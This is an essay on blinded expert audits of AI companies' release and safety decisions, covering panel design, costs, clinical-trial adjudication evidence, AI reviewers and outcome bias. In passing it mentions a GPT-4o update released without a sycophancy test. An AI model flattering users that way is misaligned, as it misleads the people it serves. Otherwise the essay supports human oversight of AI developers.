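Anthropic's policy contains a reasonable starting list of requirements for reviewers. Its external reviewers must understand tests for dangerous capabilities and how such tests can mislead. They should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there.

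That conflict rule covers only Anthropic, but someone with shares in a rival could gain from an unfavourable verdict. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets a broader rule for the scientific panel that advises on enforcing the EU's AI Act. Members can't work for or contract with any AI provider in a way that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests, including relevant ones of close relatives. The Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel, which suggests that an auditor could find a dozen people who meet a strict rule, although some will recognise a famous case.

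In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a study of English hospital deaths, reviewers went only to hospitals with which they had no previous connection. To reduce false accusations, a more experienced reviewer also discussed every death that seemed at all avoidable. An auditor who copies this should also recheck a sample of the favourable verdicts, because rechecking only the critical ones can only lead to corrections that favour the company.

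A panel should include reviewers from several disciplines, because people with different training are less likely to share a blind spot. They are also likely to agree less often. *Health Care Quality* describes a study in which nurses and doctors read the same records and agreed about the quality of care only a little more often than chance. The auditor should report the votes by discipline. If five of six biologists think a model crossed a weapons threshold and only one of six software specialists does, reporting only the total of six out of 12 would leave out the most useful result, which is the split between the disciplines.

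Training can raise agreement considerably. In *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care* (Vollam, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021), two nurses and a physiotherapist took a course and discussed ten practice cases. Their scores then reached a kappa of 0.77, with partial credit for near misses. The test covered only 15 cases, and people who learn to judge together may also learn the same mistakes. The trainers in the British and American death reviews tried to make sure that disagreements came from differences of opinion, and not from misunderstanding the form or overlooking part of the record, which is a more suitable aim for an audit.

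Each reviewer should also get a few files twice, some weeks apart and under different code names, because even the experienced New Zealand clinicians sometimes changed their answers. Two or three repeats are too few to judge one reviewer's consistency, but 12 reviewers with three repeats each provide 36 comparisons, enough for a rough estimate of the panel's consistency.

### Publishing a split

Suppose seven of 12 reviewers would have delayed a release and five would have gone ahead. An auditor who announces that "the panel found against the company" hides how close the vote was. If the 12 are a random sample of qualified experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts who would have delayed is 28% to 85%.

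A larger panel would narrow that range but might not end the disagreement. With 100 reviewers, the auditor might find that 58% of experts would have delayed, give or take ten points. That result would reliably show that the field is divided. It would also matter for assigning blame, because it would be hard to call a company reckless for a choice that two-fifths of independent experts would have made on the same evidence.

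Forster and colleagues suspect that their doctors disagreed partly because the question was too crude. Medical care can contribute to a bad outcome to varying degrees, but the doctors' ratings ended up as yes or no. A release decision can also be partly sound, for instance if the tests were adequate but the safeguards were weak. In that case, even a bigger panel may not find a single right answer, because there may not be one.

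When reviewers split, their answers on the repeat files help explain why. If they mostly give the same answers the second time, the panel contains two groups with stable views, and the auditor should find out why they disagree. If many reviewers change sides, the decision was probably close for each of them, and the seven-to-five vote could easily have gone the other way.

A majority rule can also discard a serious warning. The EU's scientific panel needs the votes of more than half its members to send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. In the hospital study, 14 votes out of 30 were strong evidence of harm, because reviewers missed real problems more often than they imagined them. AI experts may not err in the same way, and the votes of standing panel members who talk to one another are not independent. But if an auditor publishes only the majority's answer, readers can't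 consider whether the minority noticed something.

Measuring the effect of knowing the outcome takes more reviewers than reaching a verdict does. If 60% of blinded experts would approve a release and 30% of informed ones would, an auditor needs about 40 reviewers on each panel to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on a single file. Ten reviewers who each read four files also produce 40 votes, but those votes aren't independent, because each reviewer brings the same habits to every file.

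## What an audit costs and how to make it cheaper

Nobody appears to have published the cost of a blinded re-adjudication of AI safety decisions, so a budget has to start from assumptions. A company or regulator can replace these with its own figures.

### A budget for 20 decisions

Suppose an audit covers 20 decisions and five experts review each file. A review takes eight hours and preparing a file takes 60. Reviewers earn $300 an hour and the people who prepare the files earn $150.

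| Item | Hours | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 20 × 5 × 8 = 800 | $300 | $240,000 |
| Preparing files | 20 × 60 = 1,200 | $150 | $180,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | | $420,000 |

Each decision costs $21,000. Doubling the number of files adds the most, $420,000, because both lines of the budget depend on it. Doubling the panel size, the review length or the reviewers' fee adds $240,000, and doubling the preparation time or the preparers' pay adds $180,000.

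The auditor can fix the number of files, the panel size and the fees in advance, but the hours are guesses. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took roughly 600 hours, compared with the 40 hours of reviewing budgeted per file here. That review included building counter-cases, which a panel wouldn't do. Still, if each review took 20 hours instead of eight, the total would rise to $780,000. If preparation took 200 hours a file, as it might for an incident with thousands of messages, the total would be $840,000. An auditor should time one or two trial files before agreeing a price.

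An informed panel of the same size would cost another $240,000 if it read all 20 files. Having it read only five would cost $60,000, but the result might not apply to the other 15, since the effect of knowing the outcome varies from case to case.

An audit also has drawbacks that the table doesn't include. The company's engineers and lawyers have to find the records and answer questions about them. At 30 hours a file, that would take 600 hours from people who might otherwise be testing the next model. Reviewers have to sign secrecy agreements, and some good candidates will refuse if the terms restrict what they can publish or whom they can work for. Fear of lawsuits may also lead the company to offer only decisions it expects a panel to approve.

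Files about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain classified material. Security clearance can take months and limits the panel to people one government is willing to vet. This is a particular problem for threshold judgements about weapons.

### What clinical trials got for their money

Many large medical trials pay for blinded second judgements, a practice called central adjudication. Doctors at each hospital report whether a patient has had a stroke or heart attack, and a central committee then judges the same event from the records without knowing which treatment the patient received.

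Godolphin, Bath and colleagues estimated the cost of having committees re-judge trial outcomes in *Cost-benefit of outcome adjudication in nine randomised stroke trials*. Each judgement took between five minutes and two hours. The committees changed nothing in two small trials, and in the other seven the average cost was about £2,300 per reclassified event. The cost per change was highest in a trial where experts judged 436 events twice, spending two hours on each judgement. Adjudication in that trial cost £111,000 and changed 27 events, or about £4,100 per change. By the same measure, an AI audit that cost $420,000 and disagreed with the company on three of 20 decisions would cost $140,000 per disagreement.

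The corrections rarely changed what the trials found. *Evaluating the benefit of event adjudication of cardiovascular outcomes* (Pogue, Walter and Yusuf, 2009) compared results before and after adjudication in ten heart trials with 95,038 participants. It divided the treatment effect based on one set of judgements by the effect based on the other, so a ratio of 1 means adjudication did not change the estimated effect. The ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.02). Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review of 47 trials with 275,078 patients, also found a ratio of 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04).

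Later trials mostly had similar results, even where committees rejected many events. In a kidney disease trial described in *Impact of Outcome Adjudication in Kidney Disease Trials*, the committee rejected a quarter of the major heart and artery events that patients had reported. The treatment appeared to cut the rate of these events by 20% before adjudication and by 17% after it. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* found that adjudication made no substantial difference in a stroke trial with 4,881 patients.

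These results do not show that blinding is useless. In 35 of Cochrane's 47 trials, the hospital doctors did not know the treatment either, so both of the judgements being compared were blinded. The doctors made mistakes about equally often in both treatment groups, so the comparison between the groups remained valid.

### When the committee changed the result

The Cochrane review found a different pattern in the 12 trials where hospital doctors knew the treatment. In two of them, the committee looked for events independently, and the ratio was 0.76, meaning the doctors' reports made the new treatment look better than the committee's did. In the other ten, the committee judged only events that the doctors had already reported, and the ratio was 1.11. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03).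 A committee that reads only what unblinded doctors send it can reject events but can't find the ones they left out. An AI auditor has the same problem if the company chooses which decisions to submit.

*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that, in trials where everyone knew which treatment patients received, local doctors slightly overestimated how well drugs delayed the growth of the disease, compared with central reviewers. They did not overestimate how often tumours shrank.

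A committee can also make a result worse. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) covers seven trials with 46,691 patients. The committees confirmed between 88% and 99% of reported deaths from heart and artery disease, but only 62% to 88% of reported hospital stays for heart failure. Patients later died at about the same rate whether the committee had confirmed or rejected their hospital stay, which suggests that many of the rejected events were real.

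In one of the seven trials, PARAGON-HF, the choice affected the conclusion. The drug's benefit was borderline when researchers counted the committee's events and statistically significant when they counted the hospitals' reports. Missing documents accounted for nearly 92% of the committee's rejections in that trial. Novartis sponsored all seven trials, makes the drug tested in PARAGON-HF and employs several of the paper's authors, so it had an interest in this finding. But a committee could plausibly reject real events because documents are missing, and an AI panel could make the same mistake by treating a missing test result as evidence that nothing was wrong.

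The most disputed case is PLATO, a trial of two anti-clotting drugs, ticagrelor and clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues obtained the adjudication committee's records through a lawsuit. In *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (2025), they argue that adjudication inflated ticagrelor's benefit and that the benefit was not significant on the hospitals' own reports. The committee and the hospitals disagreed about 211 of the 1,878 events in the main result. The committee's decision favoured ticagrelor in 139 of these and clopidogrel in 72.

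The paper puts the odds of such an imbalance at one in 485 trillion, which is far too low. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 200,000 tries. That is too rare to dismiss as luck, but it could have a cause other than bias. If ticagrelor really prevented heart attacks, a fair committee searching for missed ones would find more of them among the clopidogrel patients. Some of the paper's confidence intervals also exclude the estimates they should contain, so its statistics need checking before anyone relies on them.

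### Why judging a decision is different

A trial committee uses a written definition to answer a factual question, such as whether a patient had a stroke. A panel reviewing an AI release has no comparable definition for judging whether the decision was sound. Blinding also hides the treatment from the trial committee, which has to see what happened to the patient in order to classify it. The AI panel sees the reasons for the decision but doesn't know what happened next.

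The main difference is that errors can cancel out in a trial but not in an audit. A trial can still measure the drug's effect correctly when a quarter of its events are misclassified, because the errors fall on both groups. An audit has no second group, so if a panel misjudges five of 20 decisions, five decision-makers receive the wrong verdict.

The trials are therefore a poor guide to the value of blinding an audit. The experiments in which doctors reviewed other doctors' care are closer to an audit, and in some of the cases reviewed, knowing the outcome changed the ratings substantially.

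Blinding is also a small part of the cost. If removing the outcome, disguising the case and testing for leaks take 20 of the 60 preparation hours, blinding costs 20 × 20 × $150 = $60,000, or a seventh of the total. An auditor who skipped it would still spend the other $360,000 on work such as collecting the records and reviewing the cases, and the reviewers' knowledge of the outcome could distort their verdicts.

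### A short review first

Most of the possible savings come from giving easy cases less attention. The heart failure trial in *Self-reported recall and daily diary-recorded measures of weight monitoring adherence* classified hospital stays this way. One assessor, who did not know which group the patient was in, read the records. If the answer was definite, nobody else reviewed them. Otherwise, a second assessor read them, and if the two disagreed, a third was added and the full committee discussed the case.

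An AI audit should start with at least two reviewers, because one misses too much. Suppose two people each spend two hours on a short version of every file, and the auditor clears a decision only if both approve it. Reviewers in the hospital study identified 64% of real problems and cleared 83% of the other cases. Two reviewers this accurate would both approve 69% of sound decisions (0.83²) and 13% of unsound ones (0.36²). If two of the 20 decisions are unsound, about seven files would go on to a full review by five new people.

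| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short files | 20 × 15 hours × $150 | $45,000 |
| First reviews | 20 × 2 × 2 hours × $300 | $24,000 |
| Completing seven files | 7 × 45 hours × $150 | $47,250 |
| Full reviews | 7 × 5 × 8 hours × $300 | $84,000 |
| Total | | $200,250 |

This halves the cost, but at least one unsound decision in eight is missed. The true share is probably higher, since reviewers will notice less in a short file and may share blind spots. The auditor can check by also sending three of the 13 cleared decisions, chosen at random, to a full review. That adds $56,250 and still leaves the total well below $420,000. The second set of reviewers shouldn't know which files the first set cleared.

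### Sampling many small decisions

When a company makes thousands of decisions of one kind, such as those about suspicious accounts, reviewing a random sample is much cheaper than reviewing them all. The precision of the result depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. If reviewers disagree with the company on 20 of 100 randomly chosen accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate across all its account decisions is about 13% to 29%, whether it made 5,000 or 500,000. If each account takes two hours to prepare and three reviewers spend half an hour each on it, the sample costs $75,000.

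The auditor might be tempted to save more by using one reviewer per account. *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* describes a heart trial that assigned one trained adjudicator to each event and collected few supporting documents. Because the adjudicators were blinded, their mistakes did not bias the comparison between the trial's two groups.

In an audit, the same economy would distort the answer. Suppose 10% of the company's decisions are unsound and each reviewer has the accuracy of the hospital doctors. A single reviewer would condemn 64% of the unsound decisions and 17% of the sound ones, which makes 6.4% + 15.3% = 21.7% of the total. The company would look more than twice as bad as it is. If the auditor knows the reviewers' sensitivity s and specificity c, the true share is

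(observed share − (1 − c)) ÷ (s + c − 1),

which here gives (21.7% − 17%) ÷ 0.47 = 10%. Altered files can help the auditor estimate s and c.

### Preparing files when the decision is made

A company could also save a copy of the evidence on the day it decides. The people involved would still have the documents open and remember which version they read, so compiling the file might take eight hours instead of 60. Nobody compiling it would know the outcome, because it wouldn't have happened yet.

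The company would have to do this for every decision, since it can't tell which ones an auditor will choose. If it makes 60 decisions and the auditor reviews 20, preparation costs 60 × 8 × $150 = $72,000 instead of $180,000. The routine stops saving money at 150 decisions, when 150 × 8 hours equals the 1,200 hours in the original budget. It is therefore worth doing for releases and threshold judgements, but not for account reviews unless software saves the files automatically.

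Staff who know an outsider may read the file might leave out their doubts. Saving the messages and test logs automatically would help, although people can still have awkward conversations by phone.

### Can an AI reviewer be blind?

AI models can read a long file in minutes, and an auditor can run them hundreds of times. But even if they replaced every human reviewer for free, the budget would fall only from $420,000 to $180,000, because somebody would still have to prepare the files.

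Another advantage of using AI models as reviewers is that a model trained before an event may not know how it ended. The auditor can also give the same model the file with and without the outcome, in separate sessions, and compare its answers, whereas a person who has learned the outcome can't unlearn it.

For example, *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats events from 2025 onwards as unknown to gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. If that is right, the model could judge OpenAI's decisions about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, or the ChatGPT account it reviewed in June 2025, without knowing what followed. An auditor could run the model on a private computer without sending confidential files elsewhere. However, OpenAI built the model and also made both decisions, and newer models are considerably more capable.

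Telling a newer model to ignore what happened after a decision isn't enough. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), instructions to use only information from before a certain date fail because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge comes from after it. The students in Fischhoff's experiments also failed to answer as if they hadn't seen the outcome.

Developers do not always know exactly where a model's knowledge ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes comparing the model's errors on forecasting questions from before and after the supposed cutoff date, adjusting for how difficult the questions looked to human forecasters at the time. Unusually small errors before the date suggest that the model had seen the answers. The comparison also has to allow for the model naturally knowing less about events further from its training data. For a single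 audit, a simpler check is to ask the model about the case in a separate session, though a failure to recall it doesn't prove that training had no influence.

Internet access can also reveal the answer. El Lahib and colleagues searched for evidence on 393 forecasting questions with known answers, using Google's filter for pages from before a given date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date, and for 41%, a page gave the answer directly. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

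The leaks took several forms. A missile database first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. A related-stories box on a 2016 article mentioned a December 2023 launch. A page marked as last updated in 2020 described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

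To measure the effect, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b forecast the answers to 93 questions using different sets of pages. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. The same model had decided which pages were leaky, so it may have misread some of them in the same way both times. But a drop that large is hard to attribute to misreading.

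Filters can reduce the amount of later information that reaches an AI reviewer. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter, a second model that checks each page for later information, date limits on other data tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a search engine used today ranks even old pages using current knowledge. A page about an obscure risk may appear first because the risk later materialised. An AI reviewer should therefore have no internet access and should read only the frozen file, plus saved copies of web pages if it needs background.

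### Models trained only on old text

The cleanest solution would be a model whose entire training data predates the decision. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built a series of such models for financial research, each trained only on text available by a given date. These models matched or outperformed some widely used older models on language tests. A later version can follow instructions, but *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the date limits make it weaker than contemporary models.

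These models are also very small. *DatedGPT* (2026), which offers a model for each year, compares its models mainly with others of about one to two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Models of that size are unlikely to competently judge a few hundred pages of evidence about biological weapons. For now, an auditor has to choose between a capable model whose training data may include the outcome and a much weaker one whose training data doesn't. For recent decisions, last year's best open model is a reasonable compromise.

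### Hindsight and consistency

Language models can also show something like hindsight bias when they know the outcome. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites work in which models' comparisons of clinical timelines shifted once they knew the outcome. Jhang's own hindsight experiment used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models estimated an outcome's probability without knowing what had happened, after learning it, and after learning it with an instruction to set it aside.

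Jhang tested whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce such biases. Across this and four other experiments, only one of 45 planned tests found an effect that was both statistically confirmed and above the size Jhang had set in advance as meaningful. In that test, the new format made one model less sure of an outcome it had just been told had occurred. Changing the form of the question therefore can't replace keeping the outcome out of the file.

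Models also contradict themselves. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how often this happens, using logs of 378 moves from nine games of a wargame about AI agents that broke into a company's servers. For each move, a player had stated a chance of success, a referee had set a target, and a die roll had decided the result. Epstein kept the moves and die rolls and changed only the referee.

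In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the move succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own target, chose 12 and added nothing, so the same move failed.

Epstein then had each model judge the same moves again:

| Model | Outcomes changed when the model adjusted a rulebook target | Outcomes changed when it set its own target |
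|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Switching models changed the outcome only about three percentage points more often than running the same model twice, and that difference is uncertain because there were only nine games. The amount of freedom the model had mattered more than the choice of model.

These changes may not show up in totals. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the reversals cancelled out. An auditor who checked only how many releases an AI panel approved could miss changes in which ones it approved.

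An AI reviewer should therefore work from written criteria and judge every file several times, and the auditor should publish how often the reviewer's verdict changed. The criteria must not include the company's own risk estimate. Epstein's rulebook started from the player's claimed odds, which made the judgements more consistent, but starting from the company's estimate would defeat the purpose of an independent review. Consistent rulings can also be wrong, and the experiment did not measure which rulings were right.

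### What an AI reviewer needs to see

A better model can't make up for missing evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked AI judges to find errors in text written by other models, with and without the source material. In one case, a system answered that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this cautious answer approved it all three times. When also given the sources, it found a price range in one of them.

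On one set of tests, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Guessing would score 50%. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore pay for a more complete file before paying for a more expensive model.

When the judges saw only the 11% of the source most relevant to the text under review, they kept 98% of their ability to find errors. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents reduced that ability by two to five percentage points. A shorter file could therefore help an AI reviewer, but choosing what to keep is harder for a decision file. Kumar and colleagues could select the relevant tenth by comparing the source with the statements they wanted to check. In a decision file, the important page may be one that nobody thought relevant at the time, and a compiler who knows the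 outcome will pick it out with hindsight that the original decision-makers lacked.

### Where AI would save the most

Trials have begun to use AI for the first stage of adjudication. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) describes a test on 1,597 possible events from a heart failure trial called DELIVER. The AI system's decisions matched the human committee's on 83% of them. When people reviewed only the 16% of events where its confidence was lowest, which reduced their work by 84%, agreement rose to 91% and the estimated effect of the drug barely changed.

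An AI safety audit can't copy this yet because it has no large set of past verdicts to test the system against. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) found in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that AI judges built around experts' standards and labelled examples matched experts much better than ordinary models did. But they tested this only on news reporting, and their organisation, Forum AI, develops such judges. The first human audits could supply the labelled examples needed to build similar judges for safety decisions.

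Using AI for the first stage would save little, because the two human reviewers in the staged design cost only $24,000. Preparation costs more. An older model could search thousands of messages, propose a selection and draft a summary. For a famous case, it may be the only available compiler with no information about the outcome. If it halved the 1,200 hours in the original budget, it would save $90,000. A person who doesn't know the outcome would still have to check a sample of what the model left out, because reviewers can't make up for material missing from the file.

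## What the verdicts can and cannot show

A blinded panel judges whether a decision was sound, meaning that a competent person could reasonably have made it on the evidence they had or should have gathered. The outcome also depends on luck, so a decision's soundness does not determine whether it turns out well.

### Four combinations of decision and outcome

Suppose a company makes 100 decisions, and 20 of them are unsound. Harm follows 20% of the unsound decisions and 5% of the sound ones.

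| Decision | Outcome | Number | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | 76 | Keep the process, but audit a random sample |
| Sound | Bad | 4 | Help the people harmed, update its risk estimates and leave the decision-makers unpunished |
| Unsound | Bad | 4 | Help the people harmed, correct the process and consider discipline if someone knowingly broke a rule |
| Unsound | Good | 16 | Correct the process, and consider discipline, just as if harm had followed |

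Incident reviews only cover decisions that led to incidents, so at this company they would examine just eight decisions, half of them sound. They would miss 16 of the 20 unsound decisions. Those 16 are the most useful to find, because the company can correct the fault before anyone gets hurt. If the company makes the same unsound decision five times, with a 20% chance of harm each time, the chance of harm at least once is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

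Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, remarked that governments rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, put illustrative numbers on a similar imbalance in hospitals that use AI to read scans. They assume that a cancer a doctor missed because of the AI has an 80% chance of being documented, while one found because of it has only a 1% chance. The numbers are guesses, but missed diagnoses do routinely prompt reviews, unlike correct ones.

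A lucky escape can even make a company more confident. Dillon and Tinsley argue that when chance helps avert a failure, managers count the near miss as a success and then feel safer (*How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, 2008). Tinsley has since attributed the failure to learn from near misses partly to poor leadership and partly to more basic psychology. Near misses can at least be noticed, but if a company releases a model with weak safeguards and no capable attacker happens to try them, there may be no sign that anything was wrong.

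People may also trust a lucky decision-maker more. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students read about a classmate who chose between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer reds, but not after a red one.

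Of the 29 students who read that the classmate drew red both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate drew black both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The students rewarded the worse decision because it had turned out well. A company could do the same if it promoted a manager who skipped a test and nothing went wrong.

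The opposite mistake is to abandon a sound policy after one bad result. Lehner and Yeo's example is Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. In September 2023, a report found that its taxis in San Francisco had far fewer accidents than comparable human-driven taxis, and 94% fewer in which the taxi was at fault. About a week later, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and about a year later General Motors gave up on the business.

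Lehner and Yeo point out that the accident did not contradict the safety figures. But California's regulator also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging, which would justify action against a company whatever its safety record. An audit would have to treat the decision to run the taxis as a separate case from the company's conduct after the accident.

### Comparing the blind and informed panels

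Suppose a company released a model that criminals later used in a serious cyberattack. An auditor randomly assigns 80 experts to two panels of 40 and gives them all the same file, but only one panel knows about the attack. Of the 40 blind reviewers, 24 (60%) would have released the model, compared with 10 of the 40 (25%) who know about the attack.

The gap of 35 percentage points estimates the effect of knowing the outcome. Its 95% confidence interval is

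35 ± 1.96 × √(60 × 40 ÷ 40 + 25 × 75 ÷ 40) ≈ 35 ± 20,

or roughly 15 to 55 points. Knowing about the attack therefore almost certainly made reviewers harsher, but the effect could be moderate or very large.

This comparison needs the blind panel. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* compared ratings from people who read that an operation had succeeded with ratings from people who read that it had failed. The difference was large, but because no group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, the study could not show how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

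The auditor should use only the blind panel's answers to decide whether the company deserves blame. Most of that panel would have released the model, so it would be hard to call the company reckless. In an ordinary review, three-quarters of the 40 experts would have faulted the company, but about 14 of the 40 would probably have approved the release if they had not known about the attack.

The 16 blind reviewers who opposed the release may have done so mildly or strongly. Baron and Hershey's seven-point scale could show how strongly, because it separates "incorrect, but not unreasonable" from "incorrect and inexcusable". If 14 of the 16 chose the milder answer, the company made a choice that many experts would not have made but few would condemn.

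Those 16 reviewers matter more for evaluating the company's rules. A rule that allows a release on evidence that 40% of experts find inadequate may accept too much risk, even when staff apply it correctly. The company could require more testing whenever its own advisers are split, but it should first check how many harmless releases this would have delayed.

For the next release, the company should take the attack into account, as in the hospital example. The informed panel's 25% doesn't show what experts would do now, since the auditor asked the panelists to judge the old evidence. The company should ask the panelists a new question, such as whether they would release a similar model today.

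The same comparison can reveal a lucky decision. Suppose 12 of 40 blind reviewers would have approved a different release, compared with 26 of 40 reviewers who know that a year has passed without trouble. Most reviewers in an ordinary review, who know the outcome, would have endorsed a release that most blind reviewers opposed.

### The objection that outcomes are evidence

In the invented company, four of the eight decisions that ended badly were unsound, so learning that a decision led to harm raises the probability that it was unsound from 20% to 50%. Learning that it ended well lowers the probability only to about 17% (16 ÷ 92). An auditor who hides a bad outcome is withholding a fact that more than doubles the probability of a mistake, which may seem perverse.

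But this calculation is for someone who knows only how a decision ended. Harm is evidence of an unsound decision because unsound decisions more often involve weak tests or ignored warnings. A reviewer who has read the full file can see the tests and warnings, so for them the outcome is evidence only about facts missing from the file.

Baron and Hershey similarly argue that an outcome should change a judge's rating only when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't, because the outcome is then a clue to what those things were. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the people evaluating them, and a company under audit has such a motive.

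Suppose safeguards blocked 99% of attacks in testing, according to the file, but attackers easily defeated them after release. The company may have left out a second test with worse results, so once the verdicts are locked, the auditor should reveal the outcome and ask reviewers what missing fact might explain it. If a search turns up the second test, the auditor should add it to the file and give the revised file to a new blind panel. The first verdict stands if a thorough search finds nothing.

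The outcome can also expose a flaw in the file that every reviewer missed because they share a blind spot. The auditor should then show the file to blinded reviewers from another discipline. If they miss the flaw too, blaming the company would be unfair, but the whole field can learn from it.

Psychologists have disagreed about when judging by outcomes is a mistake. Hershey and Baron (1992) argued that research on the practice had not shown it to be a bias. *Judgment by Outcomes* (Lipshitz, 1995) replied that their criticism rested on a logical fallacy, and that researchers could study the practice without deciding whether it was a bias. An auditor has to settle the question for each decision, because the answer depends on how complete that decision's file is.

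### The objection that experts may share a bad norm

A blind panel may approve a decision because its members all share the same bad habits. In the Carter Racing exercise, for example, most students chose to race, but their agreement did not make that choice safe.

Courts could run into the same problem. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging AI companies by the standard of a "reasonable AI developer", a prudent expert guided by emerging industry standards. If the whole industry tests too little, a company could do the same and still meet that standard. *Operational Agency* also calls for developers to act on what their own systems reveal, which would help if a company ignored warning signs but not if it never looked for them.

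The auditor can partly answer this objection by comparing the reviewers' risk estimates with the company's written limit. Suppose 32 of 40 blind reviewers would release a model, but their median estimate of the chance of a serious attack is 8%, and the company's rule allows no more than 5%. The auditor would then have evidence that the company behaved normally for its field but broke its own rule.

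Reviewers from aviation, medicine or nuclear power could provide another check, although they know less about AI. If they oppose a release that AI experts approve, the auditor should publish both groups' reasons.

Knowing the outcome of a decision can even affect whether people think most others would have made the same choice. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* asked its 692 participants whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation. On a five-point scale, the average answer was 4.04 among those who read that it had succeeded and 3.78 among those who read that it had failed. The difference is small, but it is a reason to count the choices of reviewers who don't know the outcome, instead of asking reviewers who do know it to guess what their peers would have chosen.

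### The objection that a file cannot contain tests nobody ran

A company that runs fewer tests has fewer alarming results in its file. A panel that sees only what the company had may approve a release because the company did not look for problems. This could happen with GPT-4o, which had no sycophancy test. The panel should therefore give a separate verdict on the company's choice of tests.

This is why the auditor has to ask reviewers what further evidence they would have demanded. Comparing the two panels' requests can show how much of the demand comes from hindsight. Suppose the criminals in the cyberattack used the model to write convincing messages from hospital managers, and nobody at the company had tested for this. The results might follow either of these patterns:

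| Share who ask for an impersonation test | Blind panel | Informed panel |
|---|---|---|
| The company should have thought of it | 26 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| The need became obvious only afterwards | 3 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

An ordinary review would produce only the informed panel's figure, which is the same in both cases. In the first case, most experts wanted the test without knowing about the attack, so the company probably should have run it if there was time. In the second case, hardly any of them thought of the test. The company should still add it to its process, but shouldn't blame the staff who left it out.

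The blind panel's requests can also reveal gaps in testing that have not yet caused trouble. If 25 of the 40 panelists ask for a test of a different danger, the company should run it before releasing the next model.

### The objection that a company could buy a clean record

A company could commission an audit only when it expects a good result, or repeat one until it gets the answer it wants. If experts are evenly divided about a release, a panel of nine has about a 9% chance of approving it by at least seven votes to two. If the company commissions five such panels and publishes only the most favourable verdict, its chance of publishing a result at least that good rises to about 38%.

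Advance registration makes this much harder. Before any reviewer sees a file, the auditor deposits a dated plan with a regulator or another body independent of the company. The plan should include:

- the decision under review, why the auditor chose it, and the cut-off
- the questions, and the number and type of reviewers
- how the analysis will treat reviewers who recognise the case
- the vote that would count as a finding against the company
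- the date of publication

A public entry naming the decision could lead reviewers to the outcome. The registry should therefore show only a code number, the company's name and the publication date until the votes are locked, and then open the full plan. If the company's name would identify the case, it can stay sealed too.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* followed a similar procedure. Two members of the research team independently wrote plans for the experiment, and the team used the stricter combination of the two. The paper labels its finding about what most people would have done as exploratory because the team had not registered that analysis in advance. An auditor can still report an unexpected pattern, but should also label it exploratory.

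Registration achieves little unless someone has a duty to publish the results. That duty should fall on the auditor, so that the company can't suppress an unfavourable verdict. If the company cancels an audit halfway through, the registry should record the cancellation and how many reviewers had already voted. The company may need to redact details about weapons or security flaws, but it should not be allowed to redact the vote count.

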